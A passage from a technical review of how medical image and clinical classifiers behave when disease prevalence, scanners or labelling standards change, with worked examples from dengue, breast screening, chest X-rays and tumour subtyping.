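The predicted PPVs are even less accurate. Using the formula, the first three hospitals would have underestimated their PPV by 25 points or more. Ignoring prevalence and assuming Geneva's PPV of 73% would have given an estimate within about eight points at every hospital, because higher specificity happened to offset lower prevalence.

### Dengue patients in five countries

Dengue is a mosquito-borne viral infection whose early symptoms resemble those of several other diseases. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) carried out the most direct test of output-based estimation on a natural difference in prevalence. They built a logistic regression model on each of five public datasets of patients with known diagnoses, using age, white blood cell count and platelet count. The table shows each model's performance on patients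 held out from its own dataset.

| Country | Patients | Ages | Prevalence | AUROC | Threshold | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1,573 | 1–85 | 16.3% | 0.85 | 0.21 | 41% |
| Vietnam | 5,726 | 1–15 | 29.7% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Indonesia | 1,486 | 1–98 | 31.4% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 70% |
| Malaysia | 368 | adults | 45.4% | 0.74 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Thailand, earlier blood counts | 257 | up to 15 | 60.7% | 0.82 | 0.59 | 81% |
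| Thailand, later blood counts | 257 | up to 15 | 60.7% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 85% |

The Thai study recorded blood counts on two days of the illness, and Lu and colleagues treated the two days as separate datasets. They tested every model on the datasets from the other countries, which gives 28 pairs.

The AUROC in these tests ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. Most models ranked patients almost as well on data from other countries as on data from their own, but models trained only on children did badly on datasets that included adults. The lowest AUROC, 0.55, came from a model trained on Thai children and tested on Indonesians of all ages. Performance improved when the team restricted the test patients to the ages in the training data. The team reported AUROCs above 0.75 where the age ranges were similar.

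Adding more variables did not make the models generalize better. An 11-variable model built in Vietnam had an AUROC below 0.5 in the Philippines and Malaysia, so it tended to give dengue patients lower scores than other patients. An output-based estimate from such a model could fall when dengue rises.

Lu and colleagues next corrected the probabilities with the odds rule, using the true prevalence in the test data. They measured the result by deviance, which penalises low probabilities assigned to the true outcome. Deviance improved in 20 of the 28 pairs. Some of the eight failures may have involved countries with similar prevalence, such as Vietnam and Indonesia, where there was little to correct. In the others, the label-shift assumption was probably wrong, since the correction used the true prevalence.

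The decision thresholds suggest that the odds rule can work reasonably well across countries. Outside the Philippines, they ranged from 0.33 to 0.64, and a doctor who used any of them unchanged on Philippine patients would have flagged too few. After conversion to the Philippine prevalence with the odds rule, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, which includes the threshold of 0.21 chosen on the Philippine data.

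Lu and colleagues then tried to estimate each test dataset's prevalence without using its diagnoses. They compared the confusion-matrix method, a fixed-point method that looks for the prevalence at which EM's estimate stops changing, and the plain average of the uncorrected probabilities.

| Estimate | Median log ratio to true prevalence | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 0.244 | 28% too high |
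| Fixed point (EM) | 0.184 | 20% too high |
| Average uncorrected probability | 0.016 | 2% too high |

A 20% relative error in the prevalence estimate would be tolerable. If the true prevalence is 30% and the hospital uses an estimate of 36%, a patient whose predicted probability should be 0.50 is given 0.57. But the individual estimates varied widely around these medians, and some from the confusion-matrix method fell below zero or above 100%. The team judged none of the three methods consistently reliable.

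They found it somewhat surprising that the plain average did best. This is probably because of the measure they used. The plain average stays too close to the prevalence in the training data, so it is too low when dengue is more common in the test data and too high when it is rarer. Suppose each model scores dengue patients 0.30 higher on average than other patients. A model calibrated in the Philippines would then average about 30% in Thailand, half the true prevalence, while one calibrated in Thailand would average 47% in the Philippines, almost three times the true prevalence. Nearly every pair of countries appears in both directions, so the underestimates and overestimates cancel in the median, but a clinic using the plain average would still get one or the other.

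All three methods did particularly badly on the Malaysian and Thai patients. These were the smallest datasets, so chance explains some of the error. With the Vietnamese model's sensitivity and specificity, a flagged-fraction estimate would have a margin of error of ±10 percentage points in Malaysia and ±12 in Thailand. Confirming the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients in either country would give a margin of about ±10 points without the label-shift assumption.

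Differences between the patients probably explain much of the rest. The Vietnamese and Thai studies enrolled children who had been ill for less than three days. The Philippine study enrolled people of all ages with a suspected bloodstream infection and up to 21 days of fever, so its patients without dengue differed from those in the other studies.

This result contrasts with *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021), which describes the confusion-matrix method as simple and generally reliable. The result is less relevant to the situation in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), where a dengue outbreak raises prevalence in a community that already uses the Vietnamese classifier. Hospitals, age groups and entry criteria may all stay the same in an outbreak, so the label-shift assumption is more plausible than in the transfers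 between countries that Lu and colleagues tested. Their conclusion that recalibration without a known prevalence requires new data may therefore be too pessimistic for an outbreak at a single hospital.

### How the tests compare

| Test | Shift | True change or range | Estimate from outputs | Calibration | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandari and colleagues, retinal photographs | Simulated | Diseased share from 27% to 50% or 10% | Grade ratios off by about a quarter | Improved, but measured only without a shift | Accuracy up 4.6 or 3.7 points |
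| Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, chest X-rays | Simulated | Varying link between sex and effusion | Frequencies of four combinations, by EM | Scores calibrated before the shift | Higher AUROC than networks that ignore sex |
| Ma and colleagues, CT scans | Natural, between hospitals | Different mixes of stages | None | Not measured | Accuracy up 4.0 to 10.0 points |
| Haemorrhage software (calculation) | Natural, between hospitals | 6% to 18% | 3% to 16% | No probabilities to calibrate | Predicted PPV 32–74%, measured 65–81% |
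| Lu and colleagues, dengue | Natural, between countries | 16% to 61% | Median 20% or 28% too high, some impossible | Better in 20 of 28 pairs, using the true prevalence | No PPV or cost after correction |

None of the four published tests reports PPV or expected cost after a correction with an estimated prevalence. Godau and colleagues measured a 25% reduction in expected cost, but they supplied the prevalence themselves. All the evidence on natural shifts comes from comparisons between places. When prevalence changes over time within one clinic, the scanners and referral rules may stay the same, which should make estimation easier, but these studies did not test that.

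A live test must estimate prevalence from the outputs of a classifier in use, correct the scores, and compare both with later diagnoses. The COVID-19 study at M Health Fairview met most of these requirements, but its team did not publish a prevalence estimate based on the classifier's outputs, and the classifier was too weak to give a precise one.

### Why correction cannot raise the PPV at a fixed sensitivity

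*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) points out that calibration is normally defined for a particular population. For a doctor in the Philippines, the odds rule converts a score of 0.64 from the Thai model to 0.18. If the label-shift assumption holds, 0.18 is correct, and the doctor can use it to decide who needs a laboratory test.

The conversion does not help the model distinguish dengue from other fevers, because it leaves the patients in the same order. At the Philippine prevalence, 163 of 1,000 patients have dengue. With the local model's sensitivity and specificity of 78%, the model flags 127 of them and 184 patients without dengue, a PPV of 41%. Any cut-off that flags the same 127 also flags the same 184, whether the hospital applies it to the old scores or the corrected ones.

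To raise the PPV with the same model, the hospital has to flag fewer patients. If the log-odds of the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off high enough for a PPV of 60% would lower sensitivity to about 52%, and the model would miss 42 more of the 163 dengue patients.

Correction can still appear to raise the PPV. If disease has become rarer and the hospital keeps its cut-off at 0.5, it flags fewer patients after the correction, so the PPV usually rises but sensitivity falls.

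The rule can fail when the correction changes the order of patients. Separate corrections for men and women can do this, as in the X-ray example. So can a correction for several disease grades if the hospital flags a combination of them, such as moderate retinopathy or worse, because each grade has its own multiplier. Unlike a single prevalence for the whole clinic, both kinds of correction add information about which patients are more likely to be ill.

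### Checking a correction without diagnoses

A hospital that corrects a classifier's scores would want to know whether they have improved. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates a classifier's performance on undiagnosed cases from its confidence. MOVAL treats each class separately, so it is comparatively robust to changes in class frequencies. The paper also states that such an estimate is impossible in general without assumptions about how confidence relates to correctness at the new site.

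MOVAL's estimate of the PPV is also limited because the tool can calibrate it only on cases that the classifier flagged. The paper recommends comparing several ways of measuring confidence. If the resulting performance estimates differ widely, the change in the data may be more severe than one caused by a new scanner.

Agreement between them would be less informative. In the haemorrhage example, the flagged fraction at Zia's hospital was consistent with a prevalence of 3.0%, and only confirmed diagnoses could show that the true prevalence was 6.3%. A random sample of 300 patients would include about 19 with a haemorrhage if the prevalence was 6.3%, compared with nine if it was 3.0%. The hospital could reject the estimate on that evidence and use the same diagnoses to start checking whether specificity had changed.

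## When patients, images or labels change along with prevalence

The flagged-fraction formula assumes that any change in the number of flagged cases comes from a change in prevalence. If specificity has also changed, the formula still gives a plausible prevalence estimate, but even a small drop in specificity can make that estimate badly wrong.

In a hospital where 4.8% of patients have the disease, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and an assumed specificity of 95% should flag 9.1% of patients. From that figure, the formula correctly returns a prevalence of 4.8%. But specificity could slip to 93% without anyone noticing.

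1. The classifier flags 90% of the diseased patients, or 4.32% of all patients.
2. It also flags 7% of the healthy patients, or 6.66% of all patients.
3. The flagged fraction is therefore 10.98%.
4. The formula gives (0.1098 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, a prevalence of about 7.0%.

The hospital would conclude that the disease had become almost 50% more common. It would also expect a larger share of its flagged patients to be ill, because a prevalence of 7.0% and the assumed specificity imply a PPV of 58%, up from 48% before the slip, but the real PPV has fallen to 39%.

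The general formula for the error in the estimate is

[(assumed Sp − true Sp)(1 − π) + (true Se − assumed Se)π] / (assumed Se + assumed Sp − 1).

At a prevalence of 4.8%, a two-point drop in specificity changes the prevalence estimate by 2.2 points, but a two-point drop in sensitivity changes it by only 0.1. Measuring a specificity of 93% to within two points takes about 600 patients whom doctors have confirmed to be healthy.

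### Sicker patients and different healthy ones

Sensitivity is an average over the diseased patients a clinic sees, from mildly to severely ill, and specificity is a similar average over the healthy ones. Either can change when the mix of patients changes, even if the classifier and the scanner stay the same, which is called the spectrum effect.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models disease as a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar in diabetes, with a fixed threshold above which a person counts as diseased. Lowering the population's average makes the disease rarer and leaves the remaining diseased people closer to the threshold, where a test misses more of them. Healthy people move further below the threshold and cause fewer false alarms. In the model, sensitivity fell and specificity rose as prevalence fell. Each varied by 30%, and the likelihood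 ratios changed tenfold. A test developed on hospital patients would therefore tend to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in primary care.

Published studies of diagnostic tests show a similar pattern. Among 6,909 studies in 552 meta-analyses, the odds of a positive result in a diseased patient were 47% higher in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence than in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of a negative result in a healthy patient were 53% lower. Changes of that size would raise a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 93% and lower its specificity from 95% to 90%. In a smaller set of 416 studies, specificity also fell as prevalence rose, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend, and the association with prevalence was significant for only eight of 23 tests.

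These are differences between studies, so they don't show that a rise in prevalence at one hospital would lower its specificity. A specialist clinic sees more disease than a general practice, and its healthy patients also have more suspicious symptoms, which is why a doctor referred them. The specificity of the haemorrhage detector discussed earlier fits the pattern across hospitals, but not between the two patient groups in Geneva.

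Where the pattern holds, output-based estimates exaggerate differences in prevalence, because higher sensitivity and lower specificity both add flagged cases. If prevalence rose from 5% to 20% while sensitivity rose from 90% to 93% and specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the flagged-fraction formula, using the original sensitivity and specificity, would give a prevalence of about 25%.

In COVID-19, prevalence and severity could move in opposite directions. Vaccination and later variants made severe pneumonia less common among infected people, so a later wave could bring more infected patients to hospital, but with less visible lung disease on their X-rays. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of infected patients with extensive lung shadows and 30% of those with few or none. If 70% of infected patients have extensive shadows in the first wave, overall sensitivity is 65%. If only 30% do in a later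 wave, it falls to 45%.

If prevalence doubles from 10% to 20% between the two waves, the flagged fraction rises only from 15.5% to 17%. The formula, still using the old sensitivity, gives an estimated prevalence of 12.7%. This estimate misses most of the increase because the classifier labels many of the newly infected patients' X-rays as healthy.

At M Health Fairview, reported recall rose in early 2021 while prevalence fell, but each period included so few infected patients that chance could explain the increase.

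### New scanners in British breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment in which the AI's recall rate rose sharply while the cancer rate barely changed. The team ran Google's mammography system on images from 9,266 women at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without using its results in anyone's care. They had chosen a decision threshold for each service using older images, mostly from 2016.

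| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Cancers found at screening, older sample | 0.73% | 0.84% |
| Cancers found at screening, 2023–24 | 0.71% | 0.83% |

After about two weeks the team raised both thresholds. They wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. Service 1 met this target, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points.

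The last two rows, calculated from the published counts, show almost no change in the cancer rate. The recent figures are based on only 23 and 50 cancers, so prevalence could have changed somewhat. But even if cancer had become twice as common, the additional cases would have raised the recall rate by less than one percentage point.

Kelly and colleagues believe that scanners became newer, human readers became more specific, and the mix of cases changed in the eight years between the older images and the deployment. They did not measure how much each change contributed, but their results most strongly support the change in scanners as an explanation. In the older sample, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. A service that used only the newer machine could therefore expect a recall rate close to those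 observed.

The other two explanations are weaker. More specific readers would widen the gap between the AI and the humans, but they can't raise the AI's recall rate, because the AI does not use their decisions. On case mix, the team notes that cancer was more common in the second period than in the first, so the AI recalled the most women when cancer was rarer. A larger share of women attending for the first time would not explain the rise either. In the older sample the AI recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders, only slightly more than the 6.5% overall.

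Estimating prevalence from the AI's output would have given about nine times the true figures here. Across all five services in the older sample, the AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 94.1% for cancers found at screening. With these values, recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% imply that 6.3% and 7.5% of the women had cancer. The breast-level AUROC was 0.98 in both the older and the newer data, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

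The human readers served as a control. If cancer had become nine times as common, they too would have recalled far more women, but there was no such increase in their recalls.

Resetting a threshold to restore the recall rate can cause missed cases if the rate rose because prevalence did. This risk is small in breast screening, since cancer is rare and its frequency changes slowly. During an epidemic, however, a hospital that raised its threshold whenever the classifier flagged more patients would miss more infections as they became more common.

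### Aligning scores between scanners

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* proposes an automatic correction for scanner changes. It tested a network trained on British mammograms, with the threshold set where sensitivity equalled specificity on images from Hologic machines. On images from three other manufacturers, the AUROC held up, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. On IMS Giotto machines, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.30. Sharpening the images to imitate a scanner software update also upset the balance immediately.

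The correction matches the distribution of scores from the new scanner to the distribution from the old one:

1. Collect scores from a reference set on the old scanner and from recent patients on the new one.
2. Rank each set of scores.
3. Replace each new score with the old score of the same rank. A score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the score at the 90th percentile on the old one.

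The method needs no diagnoses, and as few as 250 exams from the new scanner were enough. It raised the figure for the IMS Giotto machines from 0.30 to 0.65. In the paper's example, it cut the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner. A hospital with several scanners fits a separate alignment for each.

Alignment assumes that prevalence is about the same in both sets. In these experiments it was, with cancer on 2.5% of the reference images and 1.8–1.9% of the others. If the disease becomes more common, the scores rise because more patients have it, and alignment lowers them until the classifier flags the same share of patients as before. Some of the additional cases then drop below the threshold. The paper recommends resampling the reference set to match the new prevalence if the hospital knows it, and advises against automatic correction when the cause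 of the shift is unclear.

### A network that recognises the hospital

X-rays also carry traces of the hospital that took them, and a network can learn to use these to predict disease. Zech and colleagues found that a network trained on images from several hospitals used the difference in pneumonia prevalence between them. Prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH.

In a test set with equal numbers of images from Mount Sinai and NIH, about 97% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, compared with 40% of the images without pneumonia. A program that used only this clue, giving every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one, would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the combined set, counting ties as half. Within either hospital its AUROC would be 0.50, no better than chance. Developers who pool images from several hospitals should therefore report the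 AUROC for each hospital separately.

The shortcut also interferes with the odds rule. Suppose a network trained on this balanced mixture, where the overall prevalence is 17.7%, recognises an NIH image and correctly gives the patient a 5% probability of pneumonia. That score already reflects the low prevalence at NIH. If a developer then adjusts it for a change in prevalence from 17.7% to 1.2%, the difference is counted twice and the probability drops to 0.3%.

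A change of equipment can look like a change in prevalence. If a network has learned from the Mount Sinai images that portable scans often show pneumonia, and a hospital starts using portable machines for stable patients too, its pneumonia scores will rise even though pneumonia is no more common. The label-shift assumption fails because the images of patients without pneumonia have changed.

### Labels that follow a different standard

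Output-based estimation also assumes that the new site defines its classes in the same way as the development data. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) examined a case where it does not in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*. Their classifier sorts breast tumours into molecular subtypes using gene activity instead of images. They trained it on METABRIC, a patient collection with six subtypes, including claudin-low, which made up 9.5% of the training cases. They then applied it to two collections labelled under PAM50, a standard with five subtypes. Claudin-low is not one of them, so its true share in those collections is zero by definition.

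The classifier nevertheless assigned 75 of the 987 patients in the larger collection, TCGA-BRCA, to claudin-low. EM did not correct this, estimating the claudin-low share at 7.5% in TCGA-BRCA and 7.2% in the smaller collection, GSE21653. The table shows the share of patients whose predicted subtype matched the recorded one.

| Treatment of the outputs | TCGA-BRCA | GSE21653 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 63.2% |
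| EM with all six subtypes | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Claudin-low excluded | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Claudin-low excluded, then EM | 80.7% | 74.1% |

In TCGA-BRCA, using one fact from the labelling standard improved accuracy more than EM did without that fact. EM still helped once the classes matched, but in TCGA-BRCA it favoured the common subtypes, and the average F1 score across subtypes fell from 0.757 to 0.737.

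A difference in labelling explains the failure better than Liu and colleagues' account, which is that EM cannot distinguish an absent class from a rare one. PAM50 records claudin-low tumours under other subtypes, so they are still present among the patients. The classifier assigned 22% of the tumours recorded as basal-like and 44% of those recorded as normal-like to claudin-low. EM estimates how many tumours resemble METABRIC's claudin-low cases, and 7.5% may be a reasonable estimate of that share.

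Their simulations support this reading. When one or two classes truly had no patients and nothing else had changed, a rule based on EM identified the missing classes with an F1 score of 0.995. The score fell to 0.543 when the class frequencies and the patients' measurements also changed. EM can therefore recognise an absent class when the label-shift assumption holds, but a difference in labelling standards breaks that assumption.

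Merged classes can do more damage than missing ones. In another simulation, the team relabelled every tumour of the luminal B subtype as luminal A, a closely related subtype. Accuracy was still 79.4%, which looks acceptable, but accounting for the merger would have raised it by 12 points. The team recommends taking the list of possible classes from a collection's documentation instead of inferring it from predictions.

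Two-class classifiers have a similar problem when sites define "diseased" differently. When Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, prevalence in the older sample was 1.7% and the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%. When they counted only cancers found at that screening, prevalence was 0.8% and sensitivity was 91.3%. With the overall recall rate of 6.5%, the flagged-fraction formula gives a prevalence of about 1.7% under the first definition and 0.7% under the second. Both estimates are sound, but a service that compared one with a national figure based on the other definition would wrongly conclude that prevalence had changed.

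### Telling the causes apart

Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the change is in the images may drastically degrade calibration and clinical performance, and that methods designed for scanner changes fail when prevalence has shifted. They do not measure either harm, but a calculation can show how large each could be.

A hypothetical classifier has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity and is calibrated at a prevalence of 5%. The hospital considers a missed case as bad as 19 false alarms, so it flags patients with a predicted probability above 0.05. The flagged fraction then rises from 23% to 32%. Prevalence may have risen to 20%, or a new scanner may have raised everyone's scores while prevalence stayed at 5%. The table gives the results per 10,000 patients, assuming that the log-odds of the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The last column adds the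 false alarms to 19 times the missed cases.

| What changed | Hospital's response | Missed cases | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | None | 400 | 1,600 | 9,200 |
| Prevalence | Prevalence correction | 77 | 4,270 | 5,700 |
| Prevalence | Score alignment | 626 | 930 | 12,800 |
| Scanner | None | 64 | 2,760 | 4,000 |
| Scanner | Prevalence correction | 10 | 6,140 | 6,300 |
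| Scanner | Score alignment | 100 | 1,900 | 3,800 |

In both situations the wrong correction does more harm than no correction. If the scanner is the cause, correcting for prevalence more than doubles the false alarms. If the disease has spread, aligning the scores increases missed cases by more than half. A hospital that doesn't know the cause should therefore investigate before correcting anything, especially since leaving the scores alone after the scanner change is only slightly worse than making the right correction.

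Equipment records are the easiest place to start. Image files usually record the scanner model and often its software version, so a hospital can calculate the flagged fraction for each machine. If the fraction rises on a new scanner but stays the same on an old one that receives similar patients, the scanner is the likely cause, because higher prevalence would raise the fraction on both. The comparison is misleading if one machine receives sicker patients, as portable scanners often do. A hospital can also check whether the fraction changed when referral or testing rules did, although a new rule can change which healthy patients are tested as well as the prevalence.

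The two-stage method described earlier uses feature tests to separate prevalence changes from image changes, but Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the patients. They suggest adding records such as age and sex, though these cannot reveal a prevalence shift on their own. A feature test may also flag a change during an epidemic, since a new disease can bring unfamiliar images as well as more cases. The hospital would then have good reason to doubt the simple correction, but it would still need to know the prevalence.

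A small number of diagnoses can resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. In the example at the start of this section, the hospital's prevalence estimate of 7.0% implied a PPV of 58%, while the true PPV was 39%. Confirming the diagnoses of about 60 flagged patients would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting this discrepancy. To have the same chance by checking the prevalence directly, it would need to diagnose about 950 randomly chosen patients. If sensitivity has not changed, the hospital can also use the flagged patients to correct the prevalence estimate. Multiplying the flagged fraction of 10.98% by the PPV of 39.3% gives the 4.3% of all patients who are both flagged and diseased, and dividing that by the sensitivity of 90% gives the true prevalence of 4.8%.

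That shortcut fails if sensitivity has changed, as in the example of a milder COVID-19 wave. To find out whether it has, the hospital also has to diagnose some unflagged patients. This takes many more tests, because in the opening example only about one unflagged patient in 185 has the disease.
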